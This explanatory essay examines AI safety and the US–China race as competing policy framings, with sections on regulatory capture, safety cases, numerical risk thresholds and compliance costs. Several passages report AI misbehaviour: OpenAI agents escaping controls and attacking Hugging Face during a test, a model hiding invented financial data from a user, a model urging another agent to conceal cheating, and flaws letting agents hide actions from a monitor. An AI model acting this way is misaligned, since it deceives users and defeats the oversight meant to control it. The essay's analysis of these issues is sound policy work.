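# AI safety as an industry narrative, and the rhetoric of a US–China AI arms race

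## How safety and the China race became policy arguments

Debate in the United States over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) centers largely on two arguments. One is that very capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, possibly including human extinction, and that governments should act to prevent it. The other is that the United States is competing with China for leadership in AI and must win. Company executives, officials and academics have made both arguments. Critics contend that both also serve the companies that build AI. They say warnings of catastrophe make the technology look inevitable and safe only if few people control it, while talk of a race makes regulation look like conceding to China.

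The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, notes that the safety argument favours slower development and collective action among countries, while the China race argument favours faster development by one country and few rules on products before their release. The group finds it strange that many of the main players "want to believe both at the same time".

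### Terms

A framing presents a policy question in a way that settles in advance what the policy is mainly for. The safety framing presents AI policy mainly as a way to prevent catastrophic harm from very capable systems, and the race framing presents it mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win. A person can think that AI is dangerous or that China is a strong competitor without accepting either framing. Such stories do not have to start with companies. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, trace differences between American, Chinese and European policy partly to older collective stories about national identity and the role of government in technology.

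Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. People disagree about how to define AGI and how near it is. "Superintelligence" usually means a system well beyond human ability, but the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Some strategists expect that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. An arms race is a build-up in which each rival adds military capability mainly in response to the other, a narrower meaning than "race" has in political speeches.

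Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mostly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter it. Several of China's leading developers compete by releasing such models. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry influences rules or regulators to benefit itself at the public's expense.

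### Who takes part

The frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Investors finance the industry and campaign over its regulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has written that "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese global dominance, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. The chip maker Nvidia, the largest seller of AI processors, wants to sell to China and has called American export controls "misguided".

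Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, and many of them work at frontier developers. Civil-society critics such as the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, focus on the power these companies hold over workers, the public and the state. China analysts such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compare what Beijing publishes and does with what Washington believes about it.

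Many of the officials who write the rules come from the other groups. David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" from January 2025 to March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Jason Matheny, who helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Philanthropy also connects the groups. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded think tanks that advised the Biden administration, and it has close links with Anthropic. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Much of the chronology below depends on Transformer's history of the race framing, which is therefore a participant's account.

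### From China's 2017 plan to late 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this document. That year the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Technology executives and defence officials were soon citing China in arguments about regulation and military budgets. In 2021 a commission created by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

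The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Fear of China was one motive, but Transformer attributes the policy partly to concern that AGI was coming and that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance. Safety researchers had done much to spread the belief that AI could be extraordinarily powerful, and that belief thus became a reason to hold China back. Because the safety and arms-race framings share some of their origins, it is hard to treat them as the products of two rival camps.

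OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and the safety framing reached a mass audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Some signatories were building the technology they warned about, and critics have questioned their motives ever since. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

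Two essays from 2024 linked the dangers of AI more closely to rivalry between countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a group of allied democracies should advance quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

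President Trump kept the rhetoric of a race with China but discarded most of the safety policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But the goal of the race had shifted. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and Transformer quotes Sacks as defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Selling chips abroad helps the United States win a race for market share, but selling them to China hurts its chances if the goal is to reach AGI first. Meanwhile, the summits that began at Bletchley dropped the word "safety" from their title, becoming the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact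 Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

The dangers of AI returned to the agenda in 2026, after new models proved able to find and exploit software flaws and OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Trump refused to give up ground to China and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in *AI slow down*, Kumari, 2026). Later that month he and President Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

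The United States and China discussed cooperation on AI in November while continuing to compete. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said on November 10 that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

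Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). His spoken account is weaker evidence than a published agreement, but it does show that a government need not choose between racing China and talking to it. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, this time with an outline for legislation.

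### Four positions

People in this debate can be sorted by whether they accept the safety framing, or at least the danger it rests on, and whether they accept the race framing. The table gives one example of each combination.

| | Accepts the race framing | Rejects the race framing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the danger | Dario Amodei: binding safety rules at home, advanced chips denied to China | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh: the danger calls for cooperation, which the race story undermines |
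| Rejects the safety framing | David Sacks: few new rules, American technology in use worldwide | AI Now Institute: public control of the companies, whichever story they tell |

Amodei is the clearest example of someone who makes both the safety argument and the race argument. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and that the government be able to block a model's deployment. The same essay compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and urges democracies to deny chips to their adversaries. His November essay makes both arguments again, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes its statement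 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Still, he would ideally have every country eventually join the democratic coalition, and he supports attempts to coordinate with China on safety.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In September 2026, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). He rejects catastrophe as a reason for new regulation, but he does not claim that AI is harmless. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in the same interview, and he has told Anthropic and OpenAI that he would support them if they chose to slow down.

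Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was the founding executive director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is unlikely to dismiss warnings of disaster. He calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because believing it could bring such a race about. Transformer also quotes him as writing that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction", which implies that he thinks it could be lost. His argument concerns this particular kind of race, so one can agree with him and still accept that Chinese and American companies compete hard for customers.

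The AI Now Institute has criticised the industry's versions of both stories. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* treats the promise of AGI and the appeal to an arms race as ways for companies to escape accountability. The institute objects to who defines the danger and who gains from the definition, which does not commit it to the view that AI is safe. The Internet Governance Project also rejects both framings, but it regards AI as one more part of a global digital economy and would rely on market constraints for much of what others assign to governments.

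People in the same cell of the grid can therefore support different policies. Amodei and Sacks both want the United States to win, but Amodei wants tighter chip controls, while Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese systems to run on American chips. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has appeared beside Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, is close to Ó hÉigeartaigh on the grid. He and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The Trump administration has no fixed place on the grid.

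The grid also separates two groups that both call the companies' safety talk self-serving. Sacks and the investor Michael Burry suspect that incumbents want rules that would slow their competitors. Sacks's remedy is less regulation. In a September 2026 post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

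Critics of corporate power suspect the same companies of wanting to supervise themselves, and want stronger public control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, then points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He sees "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" as the problem and regulation as a way to change what they have an incentive to build. Proof that Amodei's warnings profit Anthropic would support Sacks's and Karpf's arguments equally, so it would not settle whether the government should do less or more.

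## The charge that safety talk leaves AI in the hands of a few

Another charge against the safety framing concerns what people come to assume once they accept warnings like Amodei's. Unlike the question of whether Anthropic profits from such warnings, it does not depend on motive, so it would stand even if everyone who gave them were sincere.

According to this argument, someone who warns that an AI system may become overwhelmingly powerful has already assumed that people will build it and that it will work. Discussion then moves from whether to build it to who should build it. The engineers who understand the system appear to be the only people able to control it, so control passes to the companies that gave the warning. Meanwhile, the harm done by existing products and the ordinary ways of holding their makers to account come to seem minor.

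Critics stress different parts of this charge. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that AI's enthusiasts and those who warn of doom tell much the same story, since both assume that the technology is immensely powerful and on its way. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres object in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that researchers pursue "safe AGI" without seriously asking whether anyone can or should build it. They also accuse AGI's promoters of using the language of safety to evade accountability. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, describes in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) how academic researchers depend on the few companies that own the data and computing power modern AI needs.

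### Where the argument needs further premises

A warning about an AI system implies only that someone could build it. Sanders and Casar, for example, take the power of superintelligent AI seriously and conclude that the law should forbid it. To conclude that someone will build it, the people who give the warning must also believe that nothing can stop the work. In Washington, the usual reason for believing this is the expectation that Chinese companies will carry on if American ones stop. The inevitability therefore comes from the race framing, so a person who accepts the danger but not the race can favour a ban without contradiction.

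Some of OpenAI's statements from September 2026 also treat whether to build as an open question. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that nobody should pursue self-improving AI unless it is safe, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He published this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Until Congress passes mandatory rules, OpenAI decides for itself when to slow down.

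Even if someone is bound to build the system, who builds it does not determine who sets the rules. Amodei wants democracies to build it first, but he would not leave the builders to govern themselves.

The claim that only the builders can control the system is partly technical and partly political. The technical part looks weaker after a year in which OpenAI's own agents escaped its controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Outsiders can evidently understand these systems well enough to find faults the builders missed, but they need access, which the companies control. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged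 some incidents only after third parties made them public. The companies know more than anyone else partly because they decide what others may see, and a disclosure law could change that.

Warnings about extinction do not release companies from liability for defective products that cause harm now. They could still take up legislators' limited time and crowd out other concerns, but that claim about how legislatures behave needs its own evidence. Safety rules could also weaken ordinary accountability through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal oversight, finds that the company specified preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress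 enacted preemption first, companies would escape state rules before anyone had written the federal standard meant to replace them.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

The political part of the control claim is that people who understand a danger should also decide how much of it everyone else must bear. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) attack this in detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute. They take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and helped found quantitative risk analysis.

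Starr held that experts should estimate how likely each harm is, how large it would be and what would reduce it, while society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits. Khlaaf and Myers West read him as saying that in a democracy, the technologist's role is limited to providing these estimates. Starr saw letting experts also make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

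Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will accept. A risk threshold is a line, based on that tolerance, above which someone must act. For example, a town may tolerate some danger from a chemical works and set a threshold by limiting how much the works may raise any neighbour's yearly chance of death.

Starr also described two scales on which societies measure harm. On an individual scale, each further day that the same person suffers counts more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A societal scale measures total harm, and later writers use it mainly for accidents that kill many people at once. Starr thought that democracies mixed the two, while autocracies and armies favored the societal scale to preserve the regime. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same tendency in arguments that the United States must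 accept some harm from hastily adopted AI to stay ahead of China.

Frontier developers currently do both of Starr's jobs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies that leading companies have each written for themselves to keep the risks of their models at an "acceptable level". Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the military push to adopt AI therefore "puts life-or-death decisions in the hands of technologists".

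They contrast this with the way the United States set limits for nuclear power, which they describe as broad democratic deliberation. The public did have a say, but late and on a text that experts had drafted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 and left the regulator to work out what that meant. Regulators relied on cautious assumptions and layers of defence, and did not directly address how safe a reactor needed to be. Until 1975 they had no method for quantifying the safety of the usual type of reactor. Expert advisers called for numerical goals only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and wrote the first trial set themselves. Industry bodies offered their own versions, public-interest groups took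 part in workshops, and the commission published a draft for comment in 1982, 28 years after the law.

Starr's method of finding out what the public would accept did not involve a vote either. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he held that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, and he used past figures to work out what those balances were. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, contrast this use of recorded statistics with asking people directly in surveys. An analyst who infers the public's choice from death rates makes part of that choice for them. By 1981 Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, where he proposed relying heavily on plant owners' financial interest in avoiding accidents, with the regulator checking that they acted on it.

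The division of labour remains a sensible standard even though nuclear regulators met it late and imperfectly. The same history describes setting the criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", which is what Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to recognise for AI. But it weakens another part of their case, because reactors also ran for decades without an agreed number, so AI's lack of one is consistent with nuclear practice. AI differs in that companies make the judgment that a public agency made for reactors.

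### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning. In engineering, safety is freedom from intolerable risk to people, the environment or critical assets, and engineers judge it for a particular system in a particular setting. In AI, the word has come to cover alignment and "capabilities", meaning what a model could do if it acted on its own or was misused. A system that does what its designers intended would pass an alignment test but could still be unsafe.

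Their examples come largely from war. They cite a press investigation into how the Israeli military estimated the number of civilians an attack in Gaza might affect. An algorithm counted mobile phones through nearby masts, but did not account for flat batteries or children without phones. These errors were not malfunctions, and an ordinary hazard analysis, in which engineers ask how each input could be wrong and what would follow, is designed to catch them.

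The safety case is their main example of a changed term. In engineering, it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its use in the British nuclear industry to 1965 and describes a document that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. To support it, they use techniques such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The safety case has to show that the system meets a safety threshold already set elsewhere.

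Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in April 2025, described basing a robustness target on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards, because a safety case is meant to prove that a system meets a standard that has already been set. They also criticise Anthropic's 2023 policy, which called for an "affirmative case" that a model would not undermine safety measures on its own initiative or cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but gave no numerical limit and did not define such a catastrophe.

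Other writers on AI have kept the engineering definition almost intact. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". In the same year Anthropic adopted a similar definition from the British government's AI Safety Institute and said the conclusion should ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". It offered only sketches of such arguments and warned that a complete case could run to hundreds of pages. The charge of revisionism is therefore too broad when applied to the term "safety case". However, no public authority has told these writers how low the bound must be.

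"Red-teaming" has moved further from its original meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its defenders notice and respond. AI companies came to use the word for trying to get harmful answers from a model and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say that engineers would call this boundary testing or stress testing, and that it cannot show that a system is safe unless the testers first specify where people will use it and what harm could follow. Some newer work is closer to the original meaning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, though OpenAI supplies both the attackers and the defenders.

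Khlaaf and Myers West cite Vice President JD Vance as an example of the political harm done by the blurred vocabulary. He told the Paris summit in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He said it would be won by building, starting with "reliable power plants". Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. They think Vance could dismiss safety as hand-wringing because talk of alignment and speculative capabilities had separated the word from this older engineering work.

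The Washington Times (2025) gives some support to this reading. It reported that Vance contrasted "AI opportunity" with "AI safety", which he called the focus of an earlier summit, so he was using "safety" in the newer sense. Whether he would have welcomed more rules for safety in the older sense is unknown. His speech also fits poorly with the wider charge that safety talk hands control to the companies, because those that had relied on such talk had won little from the White House by February 2025.

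The Pentagon is a better test because it does have engineering standards to abandon. It created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate models like these for military use. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the task force looked at general capabilities instead of applying established defence practice, and that it ended in a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned in 2023 that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities". Khlaaf and Myers West themselves appeal to national strength, arguing that poorly tested models would give adversaries new ways into American systems and could leave the United States weaker against China. A reader who accepts the race framing can therefore accept much of their criticism.

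### A limit with a number and a limit without one

Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed limiting the risk from a plant to about 1 death per 10,000 people per year. If a million people faced that risk, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year. He chose the figure because people normally accept risks of about that size in everyday life.

Starr added a much lower target for designers, so that a plant would probably stay under the upper bound even if the estimates were wrong. The published figures for this target are inconsistent, though the upper bound is unaffected. Starr's abstract gives the target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ would mean 0.01 deaths, and 0.1 deaths would require a target of 10⁻⁷. The error began in the abstract; Khlaaf and Myers West quote both figures in a footnote, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's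 history repeats them. The abstract also describes the target as a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, but this does not settle which figure Starr meant.

Engineers also need limits for individual parts of a system. A Safety Integrity Level (SIL) grades how reliably a protective function, such as an automatic shutdown, works when needed. Level 4, the strictest, allows the function to fail 0.001% to 0.01% of the times it is needed, while Level 1 allows 1% to 10%.

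To relate Starr's limit on deaths to a SIL, which limits failures, engineers ask how often the danger would arise without protection. Suppose that once in ten years a plant develops a fault that would kill a particular neighbour unless the shutdown system worked. Without that system, the neighbour's risk is 1 in 10 a year. Meeting Starr's limit of 1 in 10,000 requires dividing that risk by 1,000, so the system may fail in at most 1 demand in 1,000, which is the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. A design target of 10⁻⁸ would require dividing the risk by 10 million, or by 1 million if the target was really 10⁻⁷. A Level 4 function divides it by at most 100,000, so either target would require further protection that does not fail for the same reasons.

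The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", at which the company must add safeguards.

| | Starr's upper bound | SIL 4 | OpenAI's rule for "High" models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | A person's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant | Failures of a protective function when needed | The risks associated with deploying the model |
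| The limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| Who decides | Starr proposed it for public regulation | Follows from the threshold for the whole system | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by a board committee |

If testers found that a model's safeguards against helping to make a biological weapon failed in 1 of 5,000 attempts, that result would miss Level 4 and meet Level 3, no matter who judged it. Under OpenAI's rule, the company's leaders would have to decide whether it was sufficient. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. By August, the company was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

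A SIL alone would be a poor limit for that safeguard, however. Its figures give the chance of failure on a single demand, but a person who wants the weapon can keep trying. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A useful number for AI would have to account for how many attempts people make and whether anyone stops them.

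Some people would instead set the threshold at average human performance, accepting any AI system that did no worse than the person it replaced. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this for safety-critical work because AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably. Two systems with the same average error rate can do very different amounts of damage when they fail.

### Systems with no single use

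Defenders of the AI companies' approach can reply that a safety case needs a specific use, which a general-purpose model lacks. The same model may write software in one office and summarise medical notes in another. Khlaaf and Myers West respond by pointing to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. They want developers to assess a model separately for each critical use, such as intelligence gathering or military command. Gebru and Torres go further and want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety.

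Certification by use works well for a hospital or an army that is about to adopt a model. It helps less with harm that occurs before a model has users. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no customer use to certify. But a training cluster is itself an operating environment, and engineers can list what might go wrong in it. Khlaaf did comparable work in 2022, when she and researchers from OpenAI wrote a hazard analysis framework for language models that write code. The engineering approach is still possible for general-purpose models, though their generality makes it slower and more expensive, and it doesn't cover unlisted uses.

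Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weaker where it treats the dangers themselves as speculative. In April 2025 they listed models undermining safety measures on their own initiative among the AI companies' undefined and hypothetical claims. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reported that one model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. The Standard reported that another told an agent in training to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating.

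OpenAI cautioned that the reports described individual cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. The reports establish that the hazard exists, which answers the charge of speculation, but a risk estimate of Starr's kind also requires its frequency. The new evidence therefore does not meet the demand for numerical thresholds, and may strengthen it, because engineers now have actual failures to count.

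Their claim that the neural networks behind these models "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution" also looks much weaker now. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had found previously unknown flaws in its defences and a way to exploit a bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Researchers can dispute how far such work goes beyond a model's training data, but it is hard to describe these models as unable to handle anything new.

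Starr's approach is also hard to apply to the worst cases. He thought societies find an acceptable level of risk by making mistakes and correcting them, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone, and no accident statistics would exist beforehand. A safety researcher can accept that the public should decide and still argue for strict limits before the evidence is complete. Nuclear regulators did something similar in the 1950s, when they used cautious assumptions because they could not yet estimate probabilities.

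### OpenAI's safety cases

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

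By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. It said a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release.

Some of this meets the engineering definition, since training a model inside a sealed cluster is a specific activity in a defined environment, with identifiable hazards such as an agent reaching the internet. The September guidelines covered only training, but the November process also covers later stages, which brings it closer to the lifelong document that Feakins and colleagues describe.

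OpenAI's process lacks a predetermined threshold. At each stage, OpenAI itself judges whether its protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Some of its requirements do contain numbers. For instance, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An engineer would also want to know how often the monitor misses such activity. METR and Redwood found flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

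OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. In engineering, three layers that each fail once in every 100 times they are needed will all fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. A capable agent looking for a way out may get past the sandbox and the monitor in the same attempt. A developer therefore cannot assume independence and multiply the failure rates, and would have to test the layers together against an agent trying to defeat all of them.

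Nobody outside the company has to accept the safety case either. In safety engineering, a regulator often relies on the safety case when deciding whether to approve a system. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The Straits Times reported that the company told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the patches when they published their findings in October.

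In June, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. An outside body would have the power to reject a developer's evidence, but it would also need a limit to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's competing proposal would leave much of the work of defining such a limit to policymakers.

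## The charge that safety rules shut out competitors

A body that can reject a developer's safety evidence can also keep that developer's model off the market. David Sacks, Marc Andreessen and others who favour light regulation think large AI companies want such a body because it would hold back smaller competitors. Like the critics of corporate power, they worry that a few companies will control AI, but they expect regulation to cause this.

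In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" that October. Andreessen's complaint is more about government. In a 2024 video that resurfaced in March 2026, he called the Biden administration's push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Sacks replied that Biden's AI staff had since gone to work for Anthropic.

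### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle offered a model of how such rules come about, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists" after laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The two groups did not have to cooperate or even speak to each other.

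The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. In its account, advocates, many of them "undoubtedly sincere", first persuade the public and legislators that AI is dangerous. Legislators who know little about the technology adopt the advocates' account of the problem and pay less attention to others. They then need technical help to write a law. Established companies can provide it because they have experts and lobbyists, which companies not yet founded lack.

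Established companies can influence whom a safety law covers and what it requires, and the moral case for safety protects them from public anger at what would otherwise look like self-interest. The resulting law costs every developer something but burdens small ones most. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. With fewer competitors, the large companies can keep more customers or charge higher prices.

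None of this requires bad faith, and the institute acknowledges that a company may share the advocates' fears. Anthropic arguably fits both roles, since it warns of the danger and has promised "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposals. Sacks's version is harder to prove because he alleges a deliberate strategy. Andreessen had already applied the model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers.

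The R Street Institute also explains why AI companies might want protection from competition. It reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that technical leadership has shifted among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Such competition is a plausible motive, but whether a particular rule would protect the leaders depends on who has to pay for it.

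### What a rule costs a large and a small firm

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for testing, security and paperwork. A firm with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with $20 million would spend half. The small firm would probably close or sell itself, perhaps to the large one.

A safety law could exempt firms with revenue below $500 million, the figure Amodei gives for SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported.

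| Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers every firm | Cost if it exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| Just over $500 million | 2% of revenue | 2% of revenue |
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |

With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and has a slight advantage over the largest. But a firm that grows past the threshold suddenly pays 20 times as large a share of its revenue as its biggest competitor. A cost of 2% of revenue would rarely stop a successful company from growing, and legislators could phase it in. The charge is therefore much weaker against a law with a high revenue threshold than against one that covers every firm.

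Anthropic has relied on this point since Sacks's attack in October 2025. Amodei replied that the company had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the biggest AI laboratories, according to 404 Media.

### Sacks and Amodei in 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. On June 8, Sacks warned against going further. He said an "FDA for AI", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, could make the United States lose the race because the country was "only six to nine months ahead of China" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

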